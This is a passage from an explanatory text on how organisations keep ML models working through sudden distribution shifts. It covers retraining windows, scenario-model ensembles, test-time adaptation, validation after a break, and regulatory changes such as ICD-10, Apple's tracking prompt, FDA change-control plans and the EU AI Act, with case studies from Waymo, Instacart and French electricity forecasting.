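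A rehearsal can reveal such links before a crisis. The grocery company could switch to its older model on a quiet day to find out whether it still runs, who has the authority to order the switch, and how long the switch takes. A taxi company could have staff phone its hotline 31 times in an evening while others simulate a surge in requests from cars. The company should also test the controls that outsiders depend on. After Waymo cars added to gridlock in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, the mayor cited reports that manual overrides for public safety staff had not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). The evidence for drills comes from incidents like this one rather than controlled comparisons, but a drill takes little effort compared with the harm a blocked ambulance could cause.

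Waymo's more recent record is mixed. Before a storm flooded San Francisco's streets on 18 November 2026, the company tracked its approach and reduced its fleet. It then paused the service shortly after 11 AM. At least five cars still got stuck, and remote operators tried for half an hour before they moved one of them, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026). The following Monday, with more storms forecast, Waymo paused the service at 4 AM, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

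Pausing driverless cars before the rain is safer for the streets, but the disruption grows as more people come to depend on them. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping the cars away from major events could be a short-term answer in some situations but not a permanent one, because an emergency room technician still has to get to the hospital. An early pause also depends on a forecast, and an earthquake would come without warning, while the whole fleet was on the road. Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that companies can handle one.

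## Retraining and adapting after a sudden break

A fallback gives the grocery company time to build a model for the new conditions, but nearly all of its data come from before the break. It can train only on the few days of data since then, which are relevant but noisy, or add the plentiful older records, which may be misleading.

### How much old data to keep

Suppose that, five days after a break, the company wants to estimate a store's average daily demand for flour. Daily demand typically varies by 10 bags around its average. The company can use data from the last 5 days, all of which come after the break, or from the last 30, of which 25 come before it.

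typical error = √(bias² + 10²/days used)

The bias is the share of days in the window from before the break, multiplied by the change in average demand. It is zero for the 5-day window and 25/30 of the change for the 30-day window.

| Change in average demand | Typical error, 5 days | Typical error, 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bags | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 4.9 bags | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 bags | 4.5 | 8.5 |

The company should drop the old data after a change of 10 bags and keep them after a change of 2, but it doesn't know how large the change was. It can estimate the change by comparing the average of the 5 new days with that of the 25 old ones, but this estimate has a typical error of √(100/5 + 100/25) = 4.9 bags, the same as the break-even point. So on day five, a change just large enough to make the old data harmful is hard to distinguish from chance variation.

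The company can also keep the old data at a reduced weight. If demand moved by 10 bags, weighting the old average at 16% and the new one at 84% cuts the typical error from 4.5 bags to 4.1. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (Li, Lyu and Wang, 2026) credits Pesaran and Timmermann (2007) with showing that data from before a break can still be informative.

*A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Huang and Wang, 2023) proposes training on the longest window of recent data that the data have not shown to be harmful. The method fits a model to each candidate window and tests it on every shorter, more recent window. It rejects the longer window if that model does clearly worse than one fitted to the shorter window alone. In a test using visits to New York emergency departments, staffing nurses based on data from more than six months earlier cost twice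 as much as using only the previous week's data. The method cut costs by 3% to 64% compared with several alternatives.

In the first days after a break, however, there may be too little evidence to reject a long window. A manager who knows that a lockdown began on Monday can shorten the window by hand.

Li and colleagues set the rule's rejection threshold by resampling the data. They tested both versions on forecasts of large daily falls in the S&P 500, an index of American shares. The table gives the average forecast loss, where lower is better.

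| Training data | 2008 crisis | COVID-19 | 2025 US tariffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive window, Li and colleagues | 3.25 | 4.05 | 2.31 |
| Adaptive window, Huang and Wang | 3.19 | 3.88 | 2.39 |
| Last 250 days | 3.66 | 4.18 | 2.39 |
| Last 750 days | 4.04 | 4.22 | 2.30 |
| All past data | 4.18 | 4.14 | 2.33 |

The adaptive windows did much better than the fixed ones in 2008, when the turmoil lasted many months, but had little or no advantage during the tariff episode. A likely reason is that a short window needs time to fill with relevant data, and a brief shock may be over by then.

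### Instacart in 2020

From mid-March 2020, Instacart's metric for how many items shoppers found fell from 93% to 61%, as Vanian (2020) reported in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*. The company cut the training data for its availability model from several weeks to at most ten days, ran the model every hour instead of every three hours, and retuned its settings. By June the metric had recovered to about 85%.

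Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic* gives slightly different figures. The company's chief technology officer, Mark Schaaf, said the window had shrunk from 30 days to one week or even three days, and that the company had doubled how often it ran the model, to once an hour.

At a steady volume of orders, data from the new conditions make up half of a ten-day window after five days and half of a 30-day window after fifteen. But Instacart's orders were up 500% on the previous year, so each day supplied many more records and a short window was less noisy than usual. A company whose sales collapse in a crisis would have fewer records per day, making a short window noisier.

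It is hard to know how much the retraining helped. The metric depended on what stores had in stock as well as on the model, and Schaaf said that the share of ordered items that shoppers found had dropped by nearly 30% in early March. It would probably have risen again as stores restocked, even with the old model. Instacart also limited quantities and marked items likely to be out of stock. Neither account compares the old and new models on the same orders, so the recovery is only weak evidence that the shorter window helped.

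In a later article, Instacart explained that its models adapt slowly to abrupt shifts because they need many observations. It therefore built adjustable thresholds for how high an item's predicted chance of being in stock must be before customers can buy it. If the threshold is 50% and the model still gives flour a 70% chance during a panic, raising the threshold for flour to 80% removes it from sale within minutes, without retraining. Instacart can set different thresholds for each retailer, location and product category.

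Hiding flour prevents customers from ordering any that is on the shelf. It also stops the company from getting new labels, because shoppers report whether they found an item only if somebody orders it. The company could then miss the day when flour returns, so it should keep checking a few shelves.

### French electricity demand in lockdown

*Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) allows a much better comparison because it tested many responses to the March 2020 lockdown on the same days. All three researchers worked for EDF, the country's main electricity supplier. They trained their standard model on data from January 2012 to August 2019. It adds up separate effects of temperature, time of year, type of day, and demand one day and one week earlier.

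The table gives the average percentage error.

| Forecaster | 1 September to 15 March | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, no break | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter with a break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuned on French lockdown data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Changes copied from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
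| Changes copied from Italy, then fine-tuned | – | 2.81% | 1.72% |
| "Every day is Saturday" | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Combination without Saturday | 1.28% | 3.01% | 1.44% |
| Combination with Saturday | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The Kalman filter keeps the shape of each effect but multiplies it by a factor that can change over time. After each observation, it corrects the factors in proportion to the forecast error. In the simplest case, with one factor and an input of 1, the rule is

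new factor = old factor + u/(u + 1) × forecast error

where u is the filter's uncertainty about the factor, relative to the random noise in demand. After years of stable data, u might be 0.01, and the filter corrects about 1% of each error. To model the break, Obst and colleagues added a large amount to the uncertainty at the start of the lockdown. If this raises u to 1, the filter corrects half of the next error, then a third, then a quarter. It therefore adapts quickly and then settles down again. In a version that otherwise treated the factors as constant, adding the break cut the first month's error from 4.81% to 2.79%.

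The filter needs the date of the break. Here, a government announcement provided that date, but in other cases a company would have to rely on a detector, which brings delays and false alarms.

Fine-tuning starts from the old model and continues its training on the few new observations. Obst and colleagues used 50 to 100 small steps, so the model kept most of what it had learned from earlier years. Fine-tuning mainly changed how the model used the previous day's demand. Before the lockdown, demand rose sharply from Sunday to Monday as businesses reopened. During the lockdown, many stayed closed, so the rise was smaller, and fine-tuning reduced the Monday coefficient.

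On the first morning of the French lockdown, neither method had any French lockdown data to learn from. Italy had locked down a week earlier, so the researchers fine-tuned a similar model on Italian data and recorded how its coefficients changed. They scaled those changes to the size of French demand and added them to the French model. On the first two days, the typical error was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 2,674 for the Kalman filter with a break and 3,005 for the standard model. But Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and from mid-April the copied changes made the forecasts much worse than the standard model's.

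### Why a poor forecaster improved the mix

Obst and colleagues also combined up to twelve forecasters in a weighted average, giving more weight to those that had recently improved the combined forecast. One forecaster was the standard model with every day entered as a Saturday. It had the largest error in the first month, 6.09%. Yet adding it cut the combination's error from 3.01% to 2.54%, below that of the best single model.

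This happened because the other forecasters were mostly too high and the Saturday one was too low. A weighted average lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, so if every forecast is too high, the average is too. Suppose actual demand is 50,000 megawatts, the usual models predict 52,000 and the Saturday model predicts 47,000. Giving the usual models 60% of the weight and the Saturday model 40% produces exactly 50,000, even though the Saturday model has the larger error. A forecaster's value to a mix therefore depends on the direction of its errors as well as their size.

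This is a good reason to prepare scenario models in advance. The Saturday model needed no lockdown data because it was the existing model with one input fixed. The grocery company could keep a version that treats every day as the last Saturday before Christmas, and another trained only on past storms and strikes. The set should include models likely to err in opposite directions, such as one that predicts bare shelves and one that predicts full ones. The company can then weight the models by their recent results, which often produces a suitable mix within days.

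An unneeded scenario model may add little error. From mid-April, once the other forecasters had adapted, including the Saturday model raised the error from 1.44% to 1.49%.

But the researchers added this model after seeing that lockdown days resembled Saturdays, so the study doesn't show that planners would have chosen it in 2019. It also covers only one event in one country, and it uses recorded temperatures where a live system would have had only forecasts. Above all, electricity companies learn actual demand almost immediately, whereas a lender that waits a year for defaults could not update the weights in time.

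### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation is an attempt to avoid that wait by updating a model on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. The simplest version, for image models, recalculates the averages and spreads that the network uses to rescale its internal signals. A common addition is to adjust some of the network's parameters to lower the entropy of its predictions:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ

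Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to answer i. Entropy is zero if one answer has all the probability and rises as the model spreads it over more answers. If a foggy photo gets 60% for "cat" and 40% for "dog", lowering the entropy generally means raising the probability of "cat". *WISE-ATTA* (2026) motivates this by noting that many shifts mainly reduce a model's confidence without changing its predicted answer.

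When that is true, the gains can be large. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested three methods on small photos with 75 combinations of damage type and severity. Lowering entropy raised average accuracy by 13.3 percentage points overall, and from 56% to 81% at the highest severity. Recalculating the averages and spreads alone raised overall accuracy by 12.2 points. Each method reduced accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions, mostly under mild damage, where the original model was already right at least 90% of the time.

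Those tests were short. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptation methods on streams of 7.5 million images whose damage kept changing. All but one of the leading methods eventually became less accurate than the same model without adaptation, a failure known as collapse. On the easiest streams, the basic entropy method averaged 3.9% accuracy, compared with 34.1% for the unadapted model.

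Collapse happens because a model can easily lower entropy without improving its predictions. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes how the model can inflate its confidence in every answer or drift towards giving the same answer to everything. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) adds that a shift can blur distinct classes together before adaptation begins, and each update then reinforces the wrong grouping.

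A popular safeguard uses two copies of the model. The "student" learns from the predictions of a "teacher", whose parameters are a slow-moving average of the student's. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, show that this only delays the collapse. With the usual setting, the original model's share of the teacher after n updates is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% after 1,000 updates and less than 1% after 5,000, so the teacher gradually picks up the student's mistakes. In one experiment, accuracy was 27.3% on the usual test but 7.9% when the test sequence ran 20 times, compared with 18.0% for no adaptation. With a teacher that never changed, accuracy was 28.8% on the usual test and 31.3% on the repeated one.

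Press and colleagues found an even simpler remedy, restoring the model's original parameters every 1,000 updates. Its accuracy averaged 37.9% across five sets of tests, compared with 35.5% for the best earlier method and 20.5% for no adaptation. *RDumb++* (2026) points out that a reset on a fixed schedule can come too early and discard useful adaptation, or too late, after the model has collapsed.

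All these benchmarks change the image but not its correct label (a cat in fog is still a cat), so they provide no evidence that the methods can handle concept shift. If a stock model gives a 90% chance that flour is available when the shelf is empty, lowering the entropy of its predictions pushes that figure towards 100%. Test-time adaptation is worth considering for a new camera or scanner, with frequent resets and some labelled checks, but the grocery company should not use it during hoarding.

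### Learning from a few dozen labels

Adapting to concept shift requires labels, but possibly not many. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) turned each row of a table into sentences of the form "The [feature name] is [value]". A language model converted these sentences into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents their meaning, and a small neural network learned to predict the outcome from it. They hoped the language model's general knowledge would partly make up for variables missing from the table.

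The study covered 7,650 shifts between US states, across three prediction tasks based on census data: income, whether people had moved house, and whether they had public health insurance. Zeng and colleagues counted how often each approach performed best, including only cases where the best approach led by more than one percentage point. Without fine-tuning, networks using embeddings performed best in 85% of these cases for income, 78% for moving house and 45% for insurance. After fine-tuning on labelled data from 32 people in the new state, the figures were 86%, 86% and 56%.

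Fine-tuning helped most where the concept shift was largest. On the insurance task, it raised the performance score by 5.4 points in the 500 most severe cases, compared with 1.2 points across all 2,550. This is encouraging for the grocery company, whose staff can check 32 shelves in about an hour.

The method used 64 labels in total, 32 for fine-tuning and 32 for choosing the settings. The researchers also tried using all 64 to choose settings, with no fine-tuning. Splitting the labels was significantly better on two tasks but only marginally better on the income task. The shifts were between places rather than over time. All the embeddings came from one language model, and *Data Curation Matters* (2025) notes that this leaves open whether the result holds for other models.

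A different approach is to ask a language model for the predictions directly. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) argues that earlier successes with this approach involved only a few dozen examples and features, and that tabular foundation models do better.

### What to have ready before a break

All these responses depend on things, such as access to data, that take longer to arrange than a crisis allows. The French forecasters could learn from Italy because both countries' grid operators publish demand figures. A grocery company might need a data-sharing agreement with a chain in another country, or at least with its own branches there. It should also archive records from past strikes and storms, since a rolling window discards them. It needs enough early outcomes to diagnose the type of shift before deciding whether to reweight old data or collect new labels.

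The company also needs a retraining pipeline that works on unusually little data. A process built for twelve weeks of orders may fail on ten days of them, for example because some products have no sales in that time, or because settings chosen for a large data set make the model fit noise in a small one. Rehearsing on a quiet day would reveal both problems and show how long the process takes. If training takes one day and approval takes five, the model's newest data will be six days old when it goes live.

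Validation needs care after a break, because the usual check on a random sample of recent data can favour the wrong model. Suppose the old model is right for 95% of orders from before the break and 50% of those after it, while a new model is right for 80% of both. Five days after the break, about 94% of the orders in a random sample from the last twelve weeks are from before it. The old model scores about 92% on this sample and the new one 80%, so the check favours the old model even though it is less accurate on current orders.

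Testing on only the newest orders removes that bias but adds noise. In *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Han, Huang and Wang (2024) chose between models using validation data of different lengths. For apartment prices in Dubai, which changed abruptly, using 1 to 16 months of data gave a final error of about 0.07, compared with over 0.09 for 64 months or more. The share of machine learning papers about deep learning drifted slowly, and using only the latest week gave an error about four times as high as using 64 weeks. Their method chooses the length automatically. Its error was close to the lowest for the apartments, and neither the lowest nor among the highest for the papers.

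Han and colleagues also estimate the difference between two models' errors directly, which makes better use of scarce labels. Suppose staff check 200 shelves and the old and new models give the same prediction for 170 of them. Only the other 30 affect the comparison. If the new model is right on 22 of those and the old one on 8, the new model is more accurate by 7 percentage points, and this estimate has a typical error of about 2.7 points. Testing each model on a separate sample of 200 shelves would give a typical error of about 4 points.

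Finally, the company needs to be able to restore the old model within minutes if the new one performs worse or the hoarding suddenly ends. It can keep running the old model in the background, without showing its predictions to customers, and score both models every day to find out when to switch back. The company will also need the older records, because a model trained only on ten days in March has no information about Christmas.

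## Regulation as a cause of shifts and a limit on the response

The grocery company can deploy a retrained model as soon as one manager agrees, but a hospital, bank or taxi company may need permission from someone else. Sometimes the rules that slow the response also caused the shift.

Regulation can change a model's deployment domain on a date its operators did not choose, even if the people the model serves behave as before. A privacy rule can remove an input, such as customers' locations. A new official definition can change what a label means, so that last year's records no longer match this year's. A ban can end one use of a system and send its users to another, and a regulator can shrink the area in which a system may work.

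### A new record system in a Boston hospital

In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the software that stored its intensive care records. The old software stored heart rate as item 211, and the new software stored it as item 220045. A model that looked for item 211 no longer found any heart rates, even though the patients themselves had not changed.

Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured how this affected models that predict deaths in intensive care from a patient's first 24 hours there. They used 21,877 stays and retrained each model every year on data from all earlier years. One version of each model used 181 measurements under their original item numbers. Another used 68 groups that the researchers built using expert knowledge, so that both heart rate items, for example, fed the same input.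 The table gives the largest fall in AUC from the first test year to any later one.

| Model | Original item numbers | Clinical groups |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Neural network (LSTM) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Neural network (GRU-D) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Yearly retraining did not prevent the fall, because records from before the switch contained no examples of the new item numbers. Only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of new data. The usual test, which shuffles all the years together before splitting the data, also overstated performance on future years. The random forest with original item numbers scored 0.82 on that test but averaged 0.76 on unseen future years.

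Grouping takes less work than collecting two years of new records. But the researchers already had both lists of item numbers, whereas a hospital would have to get the new list from its supplier before the switch. They also tried grouping items automatically by name, which helped two of the four models somewhat but did not help the other two recover.

### The move to new diagnosis codes

In October 2015, American health care switched its diagnosis codes from ICD-9 to ICD-10, and the number of codes rose from 14,567 to 71,486. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* (Ellis, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) examined insurance claims for more than 18 million people and found that 99.8% of diagnoses in the first month used the new codes.

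Insurers and researchers usually combine codes into broader categories, the remedy that worked in Boston. The categories in all three systems that Ellis and colleagues examined had been updated for ICD-10. Even so, 20 of the 127 categories in one system rose or fell by at least 20% at the switch, as did 46 of the 282 in another. Recorded heart attacks rose by 131.5% in the first system but hardly changed in the second, mainly because the first began to include a type of heart attack that the second had included all along.

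None of the 19 very broad chapters in the third system changed by as much as 20%. Broad categories are more stable but contain less information, since a model given only "disease of the circulatory system" can't distinguish a heart attack from varicose veins. Better mapping can't fully solve this, because only 5% of the old codes have a single exact counterpart. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* cites a study in which 36% of the mappings were ambiguous or complex.

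Ellis and colleagues only counted diagnoses, but Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) tested models in *AI Gone Astray*, using records from the same Boston hospital. They imitated two commercial sepsis models using the models' known inputs, trained the imitations on patients from 2008 to 2010 and never retrained them. The table gives the AUC of a neural network that used the inputs of Epic's model, with and without the nine inputs that rely on diagnosis codes.

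| Patients treated in | With diagnosis codes | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–10 | 0.729 | 0.716 |
| 2011–13 | 0.723 | 0.731 |
| 2014–16 | 0.578 | 0.721 |
| 2017–19 | 0.525 | 0.671 |

By the last period, the full model was barely better than guessing. Leaving out the codes lowered its AUC by 0.013 at the start but raised it by 0.146 at the end. Leaving them out made almost no difference to a simpler model, logistic regression. Its AUC fell by 0.08 with or without them, so the codes can't explain that decline.

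Yang and colleagues suspect another change in official practice. Their definition of sepsis requires doctors to have ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. Over the years the hospital took fewer cultures early in a patient's stay, and the average recorded start of sepsis moved from 9 hours to 12, so the same written definition now marked a later moment. The study tested imitations of the commercial models at one hospital, so its figures don't show how the commercial models themselves performed.

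### Apple's tracking limits

A private company can also set rules that suddenly change other companies' data. In 2020 Apple announced that apps on its phones would have to ask users' permission to track them across other companies' apps and websites, and it introduced the prompt in April 2021. *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024) cites press and industry estimates that 80% to 85% of the users who saw the prompt refused.

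Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, lost inputs and labels at the same time. It could no longer see what those users did in other apps, which had helped it choose their advertisements, or whether someone who clicked on an advertisement for shoes went on to buy them. It replaced the missing purchase data with estimates from a model.

Aridor and colleagues compared two kinds of advertising campaign run by the same advertisers. The first aimed at actions outside Meta, such as purchases, and needed the lost data. The second aimed only at clicks, which Meta could still observe. After the change, the share of viewers who clicked fell by 37% in the first kind relative to the second. This is fairly strong evidence that the loss of data caused the fall, because a general decline in interest in online shopping should have affected both kinds.

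The financial cost is less certain. The 2024 draft estimated a 39% loss of revenue for firms that relied heavily on Meta, relative to those that relied on it less. The abstract of the published version, *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, keeps the 37% figure but describes the fall in revenue only as substantial. Meta's finance chief forecast that the change would cost the company about $10 billion in 2022 (Carpenter, 2022), but Meta had campaigned against the change and had reason to blame Apple for a bad year.

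The effect also arrived later than the official date. Few people updated their phones at first, and the new version spread quickly only about five weeks later, when Apple began to encourage the update. A team that checked its model in the first week might have concluded that the change had no effect.

### How much warning a company gets

The European Union amended its AI Act to ban "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendment became law on 27 July 2026. The ban applied from 2 December, 128 days later. The start date was already public in June, when Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) reported that image generators would need robust technical safeguards to stay on the market.

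Companies found it harder to learn what counts as robust. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the European Commission's guidelines on the ban were still a draft on the day it began, with comments open until 8 January 2027. Companies therefore knew when the ban would begin but not exactly what it required, although a breach can cost them €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Enforcement was also uncertain. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* cites a German think tank that found nine of the ten most popular sites of this kind still accessible in the EU when the ban began.

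Waymo got no such notice in California. On 5 November 2026 three of its cars drove into a freeway construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past police cars holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, according to the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

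The order still belonged on a list of possible shifts, because Waymo had paused its own freeway rides in May after similar incidents. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), losing the freeways would probably change the routes, length and cost of rides, so the shift affects any model that predicts journey times or demand from October's trips, as well as the driving software.

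### Preparing for a known date with an unknown effect

Suppose that from 1 March a law will require the grocery company to ask its shoppers for consent before using their phones' locations. The stock model uses those locations to check whether a shopper went to the right aisle before tapping "not found".

The company can delete the locations from its old data today, train a second model and compare the two. If the error rises from 7% to 9%, the company knows roughly how much accuracy it will lose under the law if every shopper refuses. This test leaves out how people respond. In an experiment inside Meta, advertising without data from other apps raised the typical cost of winning a customer by 37%, according to Aridor and colleagues. They argue that this probably overstates the effect of Apple's rule, because Meta and its advertisers could adjust afterwards.

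Partial consent needs its own test. If 20% of shoppers agree, they may be the careful ones, and a model trained on their records will then overestimate how careful other shoppers are. The company can simulate this by keeping locations only for its most careful shoppers and measuring the model's error on the others.

When a definition changes, the company can label the same cases under both versions for a while. Suppose a new rule will count a substituted brand as a missing item. Staff label a sample of orders both ways and find that the new definition raises the missing rate from 10% to 30% for bread, but only from 10% to 12% for flour. A single correction for all products would be wrong for both, so the company can correct each product's old records separately. Of every 90 loaves previously recorded as found, 20 would now count as missing, so when the company retrains the model, it can give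 each old record of a found loaf a 22% chance of being missing.

Double labelling should continue after the new definition takes effect. If missing bread jumps in April under both definitions, the shelves have changed, but if it jumps only under the new one, staff are probably applying the rule differently. American insurers who saw recorded heart attacks more than double in October 2015 could have used such a comparison, though doctors would have had to code some patients twice.

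The company can also keep a model ready for each plausible outcome: the law starts and most shoppers refuse, it starts and most agree, or parliament postpones it. A spare model can be worth building even for an unlikely outcome. If it costs £20,000 to build, and not having it would cost £5,000 a day for the 30 days needed to prepare one late, it is worth building when the outcome has at least about a 13% chance.

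When a rule's meaning is unclear, a developer can prepare versions of a system that differ in strictness. For example, the maker of an image generator could have started on 2 December with an overly strict filter and loosened it once the guidelines were final. Refusing some lawful requests for a few months is a minor problem compared with a fine of 7% of turnover.

### Restrictions come faster than approvals

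The California order came six days after the first November incident, but getting permission to expand takes much longer. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists the dates for Waymo's last three expansions, each of which needed approval from the DMV and then the commission.

| DMV approval | Waymo's filing with the commission | Commission's approval | Days in total |
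|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 50 |
| 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 63 |
| 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 266 |

Waymo itself took 68 of the 266 days to file. The commission's staff later asked Waymo for more information, including how it protects riders during major disruptions, a natural question after the December 2025 power cut.

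The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a set of rules the state approved in April 2026, accounts for much of this asymmetry. If the department finds an "imminent hazard", it can immediately restrict a permit by area, type of road, weather, hours or number of cars. To add a new area or type of road, a company generally has to submit an updated safety case and test for at least 25,000 miles. To get a restriction lifted, the company has to send data on how it has fixed the problem, and the rules set no deadline for the department to respond.

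California mainly approves where, when and how fast self-driving cars may drive. Its list of changes that need prior approval does not include retraining the driving software within the approved conditions. Medical device regulators also look at changes to the model itself.

### Predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually has to authorise a significant change to a medical device before the manufacturer can introduce it. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer describe future changes in its first application and, if the FDA authorises them, make them later without applying again, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for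 a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists as the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. For an imaginary sepsis alert, they might look like this:

- **Planned changes:** The manufacturer will retrain the model on newer patients every quarter, with the same inputs and for the same use.
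- **Method:** It will test each new version on recent patients that the model has not seen. The version must catch at least 80% of sepsis cases and do no worse than the old one in any age group. The plan also states where the data come from, how the manufacturer retrains and how it tells hospitals about an update.
- **Impact assessment:** More frequent updates keep the model current, but nurses may have to get used to a different number of alerts. The manufacturer explains how its tests limit that risk.

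An update that fails the tests can't go ahead under the plan. A change that the plan doesn't describe is subject to the ordinary rules and may need a new application. A change to the plan itself generally needs a new application too.

Suppose a pandemic starts. The plan covers retraining on the newest patients. It covers raising the alert threshold only if the manufacturer listed that change and gave a range. It doesn't cover adding the result of a test for the new virus, because nobody could have named that test in advance. Using the alert on a new group of patients, such as children, would change what the device is for and would almost certainly need a new review.

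Even the permitted retraining may be slow. The manufacturer needs about 246 new sepsis cases to measure the share that the system catches to within 5 percentage points. A hospital with five cases a day would take seven weeks to supply them, and the first wave might be over by then. Pooling data from ten hospitals would cut this to five days, provided the manufacturer has arranged access to the data and the plan allows it.

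### The EU AI Act and changes foreseen in advance

The AI Act takes a similar approach. "High-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide on loans, must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. They need a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, defines this as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, if a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

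The main difference from the American plan is that the FDA examines a plan before authorising it, while under the AI Act the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves. These providers can write a broad plan without waiting for official approval, but they take on more of the risk, because an authority may later disagree about whether the plan covered a change.

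These duties do not apply yet. The first group, which includes hiring and credit, was due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponing it took effect six days earlier. According to the National Law Review, the new dates are 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products such as medical devices, 2 August 2028. The EU had approved the change in May, so attentive companies had some warning, but the delay shows why a team should also prepare for a rule that starts late.

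### Bank models after SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the letter SR 11-7, which had been the main American guidance on banks' models for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve wrote the new guidance jointly with the two other federal bank regulators, and expects it to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

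The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announces a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of AI, including both.

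Banks generally validate a model before they first use it, but the guidance accepts that an "urgent business need" may require them to start earlier. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limits, tell the people affected about them, and restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely. When an existing model stops performing as expected, the bank can rebuild it or apply an overlay, which is an adjustment to the model's output. For example, a lender whose model ignores a sudden rise in unemployment might add two percentage points to every estimated chance of default. This takes a day, while rebuilding the model would take months.

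The definition of a model also excludes fixed rules that have no statistical or economic theory behind them. A bank that falls back on a rule such as "no new loans above £10,000 without a human decision" would probably not have to validate it as a model. That makes simple fallbacks faster to introduce, but they may be untested and can still do harm.

### Fast updates or careful review

The argument for replacing a failing model quickly is that it keeps causing harm while people discuss its replacement. If the French electricity forecasters had needed a month to get their adapted models approved, they would have had to use the much less accurate standard model for the first month of the lockdown.

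The argument for review is that a hasty update can be wrong too. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over construction zones and returned to the freeways in July. In November its cars were entering construction zones again. The California DMV noted that this happened after the company had taken corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). The incidents show that a company can be satisfied with a fix that does not work, though not that an official review in June would have found the fault.

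A rough calculation helps to decide between the two. Suppose a company loses £10,000 a day using its fallback, £6,000 using a good new model and £30,000 using a bad one. Suppose also that 10% of new models are bad and that a review catches all of them.

cost of waiting = 0.9 × £4,000 × days of review

harm avoided = 0.1 × £20,000 × days before anyone would notice a bad model

Waiting ten days for a review costs £36,000, which is worthwhile only if a bad model would otherwise run unnoticed for more than 18 days. The grocery company would notice within a day or two, so it should launch at once and be ready to switch back. A lender might not notice for a year, so it should wait for the review. The case for review is stronger than this calculation shows when a bad model could cause irreversible harm, such as a death.

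If a better fallback loses £8,000 a day instead of £10,000, the limit falls from 18 days to about eight. A company that has prepared well for the period without a model can therefore review the next model more carefully.

### Whether routine plans cover an emergency

Plans for routine updates mostly don't cover emergencies. They assume that the manufacturer can specify the update in advance, that there are enough recent cases to test it, and that old test data still resemble current patients or customers. An abrupt shift can make all three assumptions false within a week. The FDA issued its final guidance in December 2024, so it has not been tested by a shock on the scale of 2020.

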